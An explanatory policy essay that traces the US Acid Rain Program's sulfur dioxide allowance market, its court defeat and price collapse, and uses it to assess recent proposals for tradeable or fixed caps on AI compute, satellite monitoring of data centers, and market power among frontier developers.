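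Allowances issued before 2010 would still cover a full ton, so one saved from 2009 would be worth two from 2010. This made existing allowances much more valuable. The average winning bid rose from $273 at EPA's *2004 SO2 Allowance Auction* to $703 at its *2005 SO2 Allowance Auction*. That price was reasonable, since EPA's model predicted that an older allowance would be worth $736 in 2010.

The price then more than doubled by the end of 2005, which the rule alone does not explain. EPA's *Allowance Markets Assessment* (2009) attributes part of the increase to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita, which threatened the supply of natural gas and made switching away from coal more expensive. Schmalensee and Stavins add that track failures had disrupted deliveries of low-sulfur coal from the Powder River Basin. By December, low-sulfur coal in the Midwest cost three times as much as a year earlier. A scrubber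 took at least two or three years to install, so an owner who was short of allowances had few alternatives to buying them. Some consultants predicted prices of $2,000 or more, and cautious utilities held on to their spare allowances.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *National Electric Market Overview* (2008) reports that the allowance price peaked at $1,583 on January 3, 2006. By November 21 it was $465. Gas had become cheaper, trains were delivering more low-sulfur coal, and emissions had fallen by 8 percent in a year. Some holders had also sold because prices were high. Doubts that the rule would survive in court probably contributed too, but the price had already fallen 80 percent from its peak before the court ruled.

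### What the court decided

North Carolina challenged the rule because it wanted more protection from neighboring states' pollution, and a group of utilities challenged it because EPA was reducing what their allowances would cover. On July 11, 2008, the D.C. Circuit agreed with both and struck down the entire rule. The price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 that day.

North Carolina relied on a part of the Clean Air Act that requires every state to prevent emissions that contribute significantly to another state's failure to meet air quality standards. But EPA had calculated a cut for the whole region and let owners trade across it, without working out how much each state contributed to the problem.

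The court gave the example of Davidson County, North Carolina, where the air contained too many fine particles, some of them from Alabama. In theory, Alabama's plants could have bought enough allowances to cover all their current emissions and sent Davidson County as much pollution as before. EPA's models predicted that the plants upwind of North Carolina would instead cut their emissions. The judges accepted that this might happen, but held that a prediction was not enough because each state "must eliminate its own significant contribution to downwind pollution."

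Congress wrote Title IV to reduce total national emissions, so it allows the same mismatch between where owners cut emissions and where people breathe them. EPA was relying on a different provision, which made location essential. The ruling did not ban all trading between states, and North Carolina had not asked for such a ban.

The utilities won because Title IV lets "the United States" limit or end allowances but does not give that power to EPA. EPA agreed that this clause gave it no authority, and the court found none elsewhere in the Act. EPA therefore could not use a regulation to make each allowance cover half a ton, which would have required an act of Congress.

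The judges also objected to how EPA had chosen its numbers. The agency had started from the Title IV allowances, which were based on fuel records from the 1980s, and cut them by 50 and then 65 percent. EPA never explained how these figures related to harm downwind. The court noted that EPA's analysis for the failed Clear Skies bill had considered cuts of 50 and 67 percent.

The rule also covered nitrogen oxides, and EPA had given coal-burning states a larger share of those allowances because cutting emissions was more expensive for their plants. This reduced Louisiana's budget from 42,319 tons to 29,593. The court ruled that the Act did not allow EPA to adjust states' shares for the sake of fairness between them. Congress had favored particular states and even particular plants in 1990, but an agency working under an existing law had to justify each state's share by that law's purpose. A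 regulator that tried to create a compute market without new legislation could run into the same problem.

### The 2011 rule

In December 2008 the court let the rule stay in effect until EPA replaced it. According to *North Carolina v. EPA* (2008), a summary by the legal publisher ELR, the judges decided that a flawed rule would protect the environment better than none. But unlimited trading between states clearly would not last, and the allowance price kept falling.

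Congress could have given EPA the power it lacked, but by then cap-and-trade had become a partisan issue. In 1990, 87 percent of House Republicans voted for the Clean Air Act Amendments. In 2009, only 4 percent voted for a cap-and-trade bill for carbon dioxide, and the Senate gave up on its own version a year later.

In July 2011 EPA completed the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule, which gave each covered state its own cap and allowed only limited trading between states. The rule has its own allowances, so plant owners cannot use Acid Rain Program allowances to meet it. They still need an Acid Rain allowance for every ton of SO2 they emit, but the tighter state limits leave most of them with more than enough. Opponents challenged this rule too, and it did not take effect until 2015. Evolution Markets' *Annual SO2 Allowance Auction Clears at Record Low*, a broker's note on the 2012 auction, attributed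 the low price to the new rule and to uncertainty over whether the courts would uphold it.

Schmalensee and Stavins call the shift to the 2011 rule the "death-knell" for the market. But the price had dropped to $2 about four months before EPA completed the rule. Owners had known what to expect since EPA published its proposal in 2010. The original cap had also become very loose. Power plants emitted 5.1 million tons in 2010 under a cap of 8.95 million, leaving nearly 4 million spare allowances a year. The price would probably have collapsed even if EPA had never written either rule, because only a tighter cap could have kept allowances scarce.

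Companies and investors that had banked allowances lost almost all their value in the collapse. Ten thousand allowances were worth $15.8 million at the 2006 peak and $5,600 at the 2012 auction price. The 250,000 allowances at EPA's *2006 SO2 Allowance Auction* sold for $145 million, with Morgan Stanley and JP Morgan among the largest buyers. The same number sold for about $100,000 at EPA's *2012 SO2 Allowance Auction*, where the winners included environmental economics classes at Bates College. Schmalensee and Stavins worry that such losses will make investors less willing to trust similar markets in the future. If companies expect their allowances to become worthless, they have less reason to make cuts early and bank the surplus.

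### Why emissions kept falling

Power plant emissions fell from 5.1 million tons in 2010 to 936,000 in 2021, according to EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report* (2022). Allowances cost almost nothing for most of that time, so they gave owners almost no reason to cut.

Other rules kept sulfur dioxide emissions down. Many plant owners had built scrubbers to comply with the 2005 rule, which stayed in effect until the 2011 rule replaced it. From 2015, each plant also had to meet federal limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants, with no trading. Scrubbers remove some of these pollutants along with sulfur dioxide, so the limits gave owners another reason to install and run them.

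Demand for coal was also falling. Fracking made natural gas cheap, and gas plants emit almost no sulfur dioxide. Wind and solar power grew, and owners closed many coal plants. Coal produced about half of US electricity in 2005 but only about 16 percent in 2023.

The 1990 cap was therefore responsible for less than half of the total decline. Emissions fell by about 15 million tons between 1990 and 2022, from 15.9 million to 852,000. Reaching the cap of 8.95 million required about 7 million tons of cuts, or 46 percent of the total, and cheaper rail freight would have produced some of those cuts anyway. The other 8 million tons came after emissions had fallen below the cap. High allowance prices in 2005 and 2006 did encourage owners to build scrubbers, but those prices mostly reflected the tighter limits that EPA was trying to impose.

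### The program in 2025 and 2026

The Acid Rain Program still operates, but its allowances are nearly worthless. The program covered 3,236 units at 1,135 plants in 2023, according to EPA, and in 2025 the agency moved to renew the reporting requirements largely unchanged. At EPA's *2025 SO2 Allowance Auction*, a single bidder bought all 250,000 allowances for $2,500.

Sulfur dioxide emissions from coal plants have started to rise. They increased 18 percent, from about 597,000 tons in 2024 to 705,000 in 2025, according to Reilly. At the 2025 auction price, allowances for the extra 108,000 tons would have cost $1,080. Coal plants could emit twelve times as much as they did in 2025 and still be under the cap.

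Most of the increase came from burning more coal. Coal-fired generation grew by 13 percent in 2025, and experts told Reilly that rising demand for electricity, including from data centers, was a major cause. The Trump administration has also forced some coal plants to stay open past their planned retirement dates, arguing that the country needs coal power to lead in AI. *CO2 emissions from US power sector rose 4% last year* (Lutz, 2026) cites federal energy statistics that link the rise in carbon dioxide to the same growth in generation and coal use.

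But sulfur dioxide emissions rose faster than generation, so plants also seem to have become slightly dirtier. Part of the gap may be a reporting error. If the Limestone plant in Texas overreported its emissions by as much as 12,500 tons, which is consistent with its owner's explanation, the national increase was closer to 16 percent. Amanda Levin of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, found that emissions grew disproportionately at 71 plants that President Trump had exempted from stricter mercury limits. She thinks their owners were taking advantage of looser regulation, but this evidence is only suggestive because the mercury limits do not directly cover sulfur dioxide.

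An EPA spokesperson told Reilly that the mercury limits had "little or nothing to do" with these emissions, and accused critics of "cherry-picking one year of data" while ignoring the long decline. Emissions are far below their 1990 level, but she did not answer Reilly's question about what caused the increase.

The rise may not last. Canary Media's *Power sector emissions set to fall in US amid lower coal use* reports that power plants are on track to emit less carbon dioxide in 2026, despite record demand for electricity. Burning less coal would normally reduce sulfur dioxide emissions too.

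EPA is also weakening some other rules on coal plant pollution. In February 2026 it repealed the stricter mercury limits, and it has begun to withdraw a plan to reduce smog that crosses state lines. It has asked a court to throw out a tighter standard for fine particles. EPA can neither tighten nor loosen the 1990 cap without Congress, but emissions are so far below the cap that the cap would not stop them from rising.

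## Who has proposed tradeable limits on AI compute?

In 2026, when the sulfur dioxide market was nearly inactive, researchers published at least three proposals for similar markets in AI. One would limit the compute used in high-stakes training runs, another the electricity used for inference, and a third the production of chips and robots. Other researchers want fixed limits that nobody can buy or sell.

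### Permits for high-stakes training runs

Joel Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a World Economic Forum article from February 2026, comes closest to proposing an Acid Rain Program for AI training. A regulator would use compute thresholds and other signs of what a model can do to decide which training runs are high-stakes, then cap the total compute available for those runs in a given period. Developers would need tradeable permits to use that compute.

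The regulator would auction permits, whereas Congress gave away almost all sulfur dioxide allowances. Established developers would therefore have to buy permits, as newcomers would. Christoph would spend some of the auction revenue on auditors and safety testing in countries that lack them.

Two runs of the same size would not always need the same number of permits. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, and the regulator would turn the results into a multiplier:

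permits needed = training compute × risk multiplier

For example, a run of 2×10^27 FLOP would need permits for 10^27 FLOP at a multiplier of 0.5, but for 3×10^27 at a multiplier of 1.5. If permits were expensive, a developer could save a lot of money by improving its safeguards. But with multipliers, the cap would not fix the total amount of compute. If permits for 10^28 FLOP were available and every developer had a multiplier of 0.5, they could use 2×10^28 FLOP between them. The cap would limit risk only if the evaluators could judge risk well.

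EPA's 2005 rule in effect set a multiplier of 2 for sulfur dioxide, but the court held that EPA had no power to do so. A law creating Christoph's market would have to explicitly give the regulator the power to set multipliers.

Christoph relies on random audits and escalating penalties to make compliance cheaper than evasion without monitoring every run as it happens. Power plants, by contrast, have to report their emissions for every hour. If auditors caught only one hidden run in ten, the penalty would have to be more than ten times the developer's gain to deter evasion. Escalation also makes the first penalty the lightest, although a developer might need only one illegal run. Christoph does not suggest figures for the penalties, the cap or the multipliers.

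He acknowledges that compute is not the same as harm, that developers could split their work to stay below the threshold, and that governments could misuse the monitoring to spy on private research. He compares his multipliers to banking rules that require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets, and argues that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all." Whether it does depends on how high the price is. Sulfur dioxide allowances still have a price, but at a cent or two per ton it hardly affects what plant owners do.

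### A cap on inference

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose tradeable limits on compute used for inference, but not for training. They want to reduce AI's energy use and help smaller companies compete. They estimate that OpenAI performs around 10^27 FLOP of inference a year to answer 2.5 billion prompts a day, about as much compute as it takes to train a state-of-the-art model.

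They argue against a cap on training, and fear that a cap on all the compute used in AI development would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". They also point out that inference earns companies most of their revenue and causes an outsized share of AI's carbon emissions.

Companies that use more than a set number of FLOP would have to join, and would receive free allowances for the electricity they use in inference. Bornstein and Bedi worry that if companies had to buy their allowances they would move abroad. The formula comes from carbon markets:

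allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of FLOP the company performs, perhaps averaged over two years. The benchmark is how much electricity a company should need per FLOP. Some carbon markets set theirs at the level of the most efficient 10 percent of producers. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the regulator can raise it to reward clean energy or lower it to punish past violations.

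Suppose two companies each perform 10^27 FLOP of inference a year, the benchmark is 2 gigawatt-hours (GWh) per 10^25 FLOP, and the assistance factor is 1. Each company gets allowances for 200 GWh.

| Company | Electricity per 10^25 FLOP | Electricity needed | Allowances left or missing | FLOP possible without trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 1.6 GWh | 160 GWh | 40 GWh left | 1.25×10^27 |
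| Inefficient | 2.5 GWh | 250 GWh | 50 GWh missing | 8×10^26 |

The efficient company can bank its spare allowances or sell them to the inefficient one. Even if the inefficient company buys them all, it is still 10 GWh short, so it has to do less inference or waste less electricity. Bornstein and Bedi say that a company that exceeds its allowances should face harsh penalties, but they do not say how harsh.

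The Acid Rain Program used a similar formula, but with a fixed baseline. Under Bornstein and Bedi's formula, a company that doubles its inference eventually gets twice as many allowances, so the formula limits electricity per FLOP but not total electricity. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, and say that this would reduce total FLOP. A lower benchmark would reduce the electricity allowed per FLOP, but companies could still perform more FLOP.

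### What the theorem proves

Bornstein and Bedi also prove that companies in their market would use fewer FLOP than they would without it. They assume that a company without a market chooses the number of FLOP, *x*, that maximizes:

u(x) = −x^(−k) − ax

The first term is the model's error, which shrinks as the company uses more compute, at a rate set by *k*. The second is the cost of electricity, cooling and equipment, at *a* per FLOP. The company keeps adding compute until the improvement from one more FLOP is worth no more than its cost, which happens at:

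x = (k ÷ a)^(1/(k+1))

In the market, the company can also buy or sell the right to perform a FLOP at a price *b*. Every FLOP it uses is then one it cannot sell, so the real cost of a FLOP rises from *a* to *a* + *b*:

x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

The company uses less compute than before whenever the permit price is above zero. If *k* is 1 and *a* is 0.01, it uses 10 units without the market and about 7.1 at a permit price of 0.01, a reduction of 29 percent.

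The reduction doesn't depend on the company's allowance, which determines only whether the company buys or sells. It comes entirely from the price, which the theorem takes as given. In a real market, the price depends on how many allowances the regulator issues. If there are too many, the price falls toward zero, and so does the reduction. Bornstein and Bedi also find that a company with a large enough allowance can end up better off than without a cap. Not every company can gain this way through sales alone, because some have to buy the allowances that others sell.

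The theorem covers a single year without banking. It also assumes that a company's allowance does not depend on how much compute it uses, which contradicts the allocation formula. A company exactly at the benchmark needs an allowance for each extra FLOP, but under the formula it gets about the same amount back in later years. That removes most of the extra cost the theorem relies on. The company would still save money by using less electricity per FLOP. That may be enough for Bornstein and Bedi's purposes, but it would not limit compute.

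They argue that scarcity makes developers more efficient, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built competitive models cheaply while US export controls restricted its access to chips. This example is more encouraging for a policy meant to save energy than for one meant to limit what AI can do.

### Permits to build chips and robots

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out a much larger scheme, called Plan A. The nonprofit presents it as a detailed fictional scenario but describes the plan as "a recommendation, not a prediction." In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI far smarter than people) and to delay it until 2040. Participating countries also limit how many robots and how much computing hardware they build.

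*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes the scenario's terms, under which production of robots and compute may grow fourfold each year. In 2032 the United States has a cap of 80 million robots and compute equal to 5 billion H100 chips. Demand is so strong that a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, instead describe a compute cap-and-trade system that limits growth to one doubling a year. Three years of doubling would multiply production by 8, compared with 64 for quadrupling. The scenario's own wording is the better source. Rodriguez and Cox may mean the growth of the whole economy, which is about 85 percent a year in the scenario.

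Either way, this cap would not stop anyone from training a very large model. At peak speed, 5 billion H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the state laws, in 20 seconds. Plan A controls training through other rules. Companies must publish their AI research, and inspectors monitor data centers for secret training. Around 2035, countries almost completely stop making AI more capable.

Governments auction the permits in the scenario, according to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. Most of the fees go to American adults as a "Citizen's Dividend", according to a passage quoted in Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab*. The dividend starts at $45,000 a person in 2032, which would cost about $12 trillion for today's 270 million or so adults. Selling all 80 million robot permits at $200,000 each would raise $16 trillion, so the figures are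 at least consistent with each other.

Revenue on that scale requires an economy that depends heavily on robots and chips. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) argue in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that AI could create one. If AI could do every essential job, they argue, the scarce resource would be the hardware it runs on and the machines it operates, and the owners of that capital would eventually receive nearly all income. A permit auction would collect some of that income for the public. They consider compute and robot permits among other policies, but favor giving everyone a share of capital, or a basic income paid for by taxing it.

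If a country cheats and the deal breaks down, the United States and China can destroy each other's computing hardware, a threat the scenario calls mutually assured compute destruction. This might deter a government from abandoning the agreement, but it would be wildly disproportionate as a response to a company that built a few hundred more robots than allowed. A working permit market would also need ordinary penalties for companies, such as fines.

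The LessWrong reviewer supports most of Plan A but expects the robot cap to be the hardest part to negotiate. The United States would object to a cap based on how many robots each country already has, and a cap based on population would reduce China's lead. Governments would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. Congress faced a similar problem when it divided up the sulfur dioxide allowances, but it could settle it by a vote. The reviewer suggests leaving robots out of the main deal for a year or two.

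Another objection is that Plan A allows too much growth. The review cites the researcher Tom Davidson, who worries that if the agreement collapsed, developers could use all the extra hardware at once, and AI might improve much faster than if there had never been a deal. The reviewer thinks the danger depends more on how well people understand AI safety by then, and that the delay would improve that understanding.

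Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* notes that America makes only good choices in the scenario, while other countries behave as they naturally would. The scenario therefore shows how such permits might fit into a larger plan, but it is not evidence that governments would agree to them.

### Fixed caps

Several researchers who want to prevent superintelligence have proposed compute limits without trading. In a 2023 treaty draft, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil call for a global ban on using more than an agreed amount of compute to develop an AI system. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a more detailed draft in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the estimated training compute for GPT-4, and inspectors would track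 the world's AI chips to enforce the ban.

Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* gives a looser example, with limits of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running a model. About 100,000 H100s could reach the second limit at peak speed. Aguirre adds fine-tuning compute to the original model's training compute to stop developers from getting around the training limit by training in stages. If a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, the larger model's training compute counts too.

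He does not count trial models that people have looked at and discarded. A developer could therefore train ten models with 9×10^26 FLOP each, keep the best one, and stay under the limit, whereas a compute quota would count all 9×10^27 FLOP.

Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, have since proposed a limit that companies could adopt sooner. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), they want companies to log all their computing work, have outside auditors check the records, and publish the share of compute that goes toward making AI more capable. In their example, a company cuts that share from 66 percent to 20 percent and uses more of its chips to serve customers. Like the proposed California law, this would limit a share of compute, not the total.

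### Should developers be able to trade their quotas?

The main argument for trading, as with sulfur dioxide, is that it lets those who gain most from an activity do more of it without raising the total. If an extra 10^27 FLOP would earn one developer $300 million and another $900 million, both gain if the first sells its permits to the second at any price in between. Officials would not have to decide which company deserved the compute, and they could see from the price how much the cap was costing developers. A smaller company could sell permits to raise money. If auction revenue paid for something popular, such as Plan A's dividend, voters might support a stricter cap.

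The sulfur dioxide market let owners reach the same total emissions at a lower cost, and trading left most of the damage unchanged. With compute, however, the developer that will pay $900 million for more may be about to train the most dangerous model. Trading could then increase the danger even if total compute did not change. A fixed quota for each developer at least limits how much any one of them can use.

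Christoph takes carbon markets as a model, and so do Bornstein and Bedi. Christoph discusses the EU's market and never mentions the Acid Rain Program. Bornstein and Bedi cite work by Schmalensee and Stavins on cap-and-trade, but they name only the carbon markets of the EU, China, California and South Korea. A good reason to look to Europe is that governments there tightened the cap after prices crashed, which EPA could not do. According to Christoph, emissions covered by the EU market have fallen by about 47 percent, though other policies and cheaper clean energy account for some of that.

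For deciding whether to allow trading, however, sulfur dioxide is a better comparison than carbon dioxide, because the harm from compute depends on who uses it and what they train. The harm from sulfur dioxide depends on where it is emitted, and trading moved some of the pollution toward more crowded areas. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so it makes no difference to the climate who buys the allowance.

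The Acid Rain Program also suggests a compromise. Power plants had to meet local air quality limits no matter how many allowances their owners bought. Similarly, a government could let developers trade shares of a national compute total but set a ceiling on the compute used to train any single model, regardless of how many permits its developer held. With a ceiling of 2×10^27 FLOP, a developer with permits for 3×10^27 could train two models of 1.5×10^27 each, but not one of 3×10^27. The ceiling would also make permits less valuable, since the developers willing to pay the most might be those that wanted to exceed it.

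## Are there few enough developers to supervise and enough to trade?

Having fewer companies makes supervision easier but usually makes a market work less well. The sulfur dioxide market had about the right number for both supervision and trading. According to EPA's *Program Basics*, the program applies only to units whose generators exceed 25 megawatts, so EPA can ignore smaller ones. In 2023 it covered 3,236 units at 1,135 plants. Many companies own several plants, so the number of owners was probably in the hundreds. EPA could keep accounts for all of them, and no single owner could easily control the price.

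Far fewer companies train frontier models. That should make them easier to supervise, but they may be too few to form a working market.

### Counting developers, models and data centers

The AI figures in this table are based on estimates by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the compute behind AI models.

| What a regulator might count | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants in the Acid Rain Program | 1,135 | 2023 |
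| Developers with a model above 10^25 FLOP | 12 | mid-2025 |
| Models above 10^25 FLOP | 33 | mid-2025 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | mid-2025 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP (projected) | about 30 | start of 2027 |
| Known data centers that could perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | about 40 | June 2026 |

Seven of the 12 developers are American and three are Chinese. The others are Mistral in France and Aramco in Saudi Arabia. There may be more than 12, because another 22 models might also have passed 10^25 FLOP. Few developers publish their training compute, so Epoch AI often had to infer it from benchmark scores. On models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Of the two models estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 is well above that threshold, but the figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is speculative and its true compute could be below the threshold.

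Under a quota, a regulator would keep one account for each developer, even if that developer released several models a year. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten. Belfield wrote in 2024 that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. The number of models is growing quickly, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI laws should apply to companies that spend more than a set amount on research or compute, partly because a fixed FLOP threshold captures more and more models that are no longer at the frontier.

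The group is small enough for its members to discuss limits directly. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published data on his company's pre-training progress. He proposed that developers adopt common limits and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the same kind of data for his company.

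The number of data centers that could carry out a given training run depends on how long the run may take. Runs typically achieve only part of a chip's peak speed. At 40 percent of peak speed, about 32,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. About 40 of the sites in Epoch AI's dataset had the equivalent of at least that many H100s by June 2026. But Cottier (2026) reports in *Largest AI Data Center* that the dataset covered only 26 percent of the world's AI computing capacity that March, so there are probably many more such sites.

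### Watching data centers from outside

A domestic law could require developers to report their compute. An international agreement would depend more on what outsiders can see, especially if a government did not want to cooperate. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much outsiders can learn without inspecting a site.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, describe how Epoch AI estimated the data center's size from satellite images. The researchers began with the cooling equipment, because AI servers give off far more heat than ordinary ones. They left out buildings in the north of the campus, which had few cooling towers. They calculated that four other buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment, based on the type, size and number of their cooling units. Water vapor above the towers and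 colored traces of moving fans helped them decide that three of the four were running.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips the company could have installed at the site, allowing four months between sale and use. It concludes that the site had about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The calculation also assumes that about 76 percent of the site's racks are in use, the reported rate for the surrounding area.

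The 90 percent confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilization, the low figure would allow a 90-day run of 1.1×10^26 FLOP and the high figure one of 4.4×10^26. Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident that Horinger could host a run above 10^26 FLOP, but the estimate is too uncertain for them to enforce a quota.

SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, is easier to assess. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* draws on a company filing that gave the number of processors in each construction phase, which the researchers could compare with the cooling equipment and gas turbines visible from above. In August 2026, Epoch AI put the site at 1,112,000 H100 equivalents, about 14 times Horinger. By the end of November, it had raised the figure to 1,475,000, or 18 times. If the increase reflects new chips, an inspector's count could be badly out of date within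 months.

Satellite images also reveal little about who is using a site or for what. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes the chips at a Chinese data center even larger than Horinger as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance". Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, note that published estimates of China's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15.

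Small sites are a further problem because those using less than 100 megawatts are harder to find, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Colossus 2 needed about 0.85 kilowatts per H100 equivalent in August, so a site with the same chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days with about 27 megawatts. A site with Huawei's less efficient chips would need about 67 megawatts. Performing 10^27 FLOP in the same time would take ten times as much power in either case, which is much harder to hide. Outside observation is therefore more useful for enforcing a high threshold than a low one.

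### Landlords and chip makers

A regulator could learn more from the companies that supply compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so a regulator could compare their reports with their cloud providers' records. This comparison would work less well for Google, which owns its data centers and designs its own chips.

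Supervising only the leading developers would not be enough. Epoch AI estimates that the top five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and a newcomer might rent some of the rest.

The chips come from even fewer companies. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the advanced AI chips used outside China, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of them. Huawei is China's leading designer, but Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to produce only about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. With so few suppliers, a government could check most chip sales. Belfield suggests that governments could require developers to accept supervision before they accumulate large numbers of chips.

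### Can one company move the permit price?

The small number of developers is less helpful for trading. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates of the compute that five leading developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | H100 equivalents | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% |
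| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 10% |

The figures include inference and are uncertain. Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Economists measure concentration by adding the squares of the companies' percentage shares. If a regulator gave out free permits in proportion to these figures, much as Congress based free allowances on past fuel use, the total would be about 2,200. The US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

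Robert Hahn's *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (1984) shows how one large company can distort a permit market. Suppose a developer has 100 spare permits, each for 10^25 FLOP. It can sell all 100 at $4 million each and earn $400 million, or sell only 60 at $8 million each and earn $480 million. It therefore earns more by withholding 40 permits, even though other developers would have paid at least $4 million for each. A large buyer can keep the price down by buying fewer permits than it could profitably use.

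Hahn showed that trading minimizes total costs only if the large company starts with exactly as many permits as it would use in a competitive market. If it starts with more, it sells too few, and if it starts with fewer, it buys too few. A government that divided compute permits for political reasons, as Congress did with sulfur dioxide allowances, could therefore make the market less efficient.

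### Would developers sell to their rivals?

Hahn's large company only wants to make money from its permits. A developer might also refuse to sell its permits in order to hold back a competitor. Walter Misiolek and Harold Elder analyzed this strategy in *Exclusionary Manipulation of Markets for Pollution Rights* (1989) and found that a company may buy more permits than it needs because this raises its rivals' costs.

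Utilities had little reason to do this in the 1990s, because most of them had a monopoly in their own territory. A utility in Ohio could sell allowances to one in Georgia without losing any customers. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, so the lowest price a developer will accept for a permit is:

lowest price = value of the permit in its own work + profit it expects to lose to the buyer

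For most utilities, the second term was close to zero. For an AI developer, it could be larger than the first.

Yet AI companies already rent compute to their competitors. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* reports that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the compute at the Colossus 1 site, which belongs to SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI's Grok models compete with Anthropic's Claude. The site has the equivalent of 276,000 H100s, enough for about 8.6×10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent utilization. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, Grok 4's, used less than that, an estimated 5×10^26 FLOP. Anthropic also uses part of Colossus 2, and SpaceX rents capacity to Google. OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute from companies including Microsoft and Google, which develop their own models.

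These deals are good evidence that competitors will trade for a high enough price, but a cap would give them more reason to refuse. If SpaceX had turned Anthropic down, Anthropic could have looked for another landlord or waited for new data centers, while SpaceX would have lost the rent and probably gained little. Under a cap, nobody could create more permits, so a refusal would do the rival more harm. Some landlords also benefit when their tenants succeed, because Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. A sale of permits between OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete closely and have no such ties, would be a harder test of whether competitors will trade.

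### A market with three developers

Trading creates gains only if developers value extra compute differently. The Colossus 1 deal suggests they sometimes do, since SpaceX presumably expected to earn more from renting out the site than from using it. However, Anthropic may have wanted much of that compute for inference, to serve its growing number of customers. There is less evidence about how differently developers value training compute.

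Suppose developers A, B and C each receive permits for two blocks of 10^27 FLOP. The table shows each block's value to each developer, in millions of dollars. A fourth block would be worth very little to anyone.

| Block | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 900 | 900 | 600 |
| Second | 800 | 500 | 200 |
| Third | 700 | 300 | 100 |

Without trading, each developer uses two blocks, and the six blocks are worth $3.9 billion in total. Suppose they trade, each considering only what a block is worth in its own work. C might sell its second block to A for $400 million. That block is worth $200 million to C and $700 million to A, so the total rises to $4.4 billion.

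But suppose A's larger model would also force C to cut its prices, which would cost C $700 million. C's customers would save the same amount, so society would lose nothing, but C has no reason to consider their savings. C would now want at least $900 million for its block, and A would pay no more than $700 million, so C would refuse to sell. A could still buy B's second block for about $600 million, but this would raise the total to only $4.1 billion, because B had a better use for its block than C did.

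C can do more damage by buying B's block. The block is worth $100 million to C for its own work and another $700 million because buying it keeps A from expanding, so C can offer $750 million and outbid A.

| Outcome | Blocks used by A, B and C | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quotas | 2, 2, 2 | $3.9 billion |
| Honest trading | 3, 2, 1 | $4.4 billion |
| C refuses to sell | 3, 1, 2 | $4.1 billion |
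| C buys B's block | 2, 1, 3 | $3.5 billion |

In the last case, trading allocates the permits less efficiently than fixed quotas would have. Hoarding therefore undermines the economic argument for trading, but it does not by itself weaken the cap, since the developers use 6×10^27 FLOP in every case.

With 50 developers, C would have to outbid A for every spare permit on the market, which would soon cost more than it was worth. A regulator could bring in more developers by lowering the threshold, but this would make supervision harder. At 10^25 FLOP, a 90-day run on the same chips as Colossus 2 would need a site of less than 3 megawatts, and sites are already hard to detect at much larger sizes.

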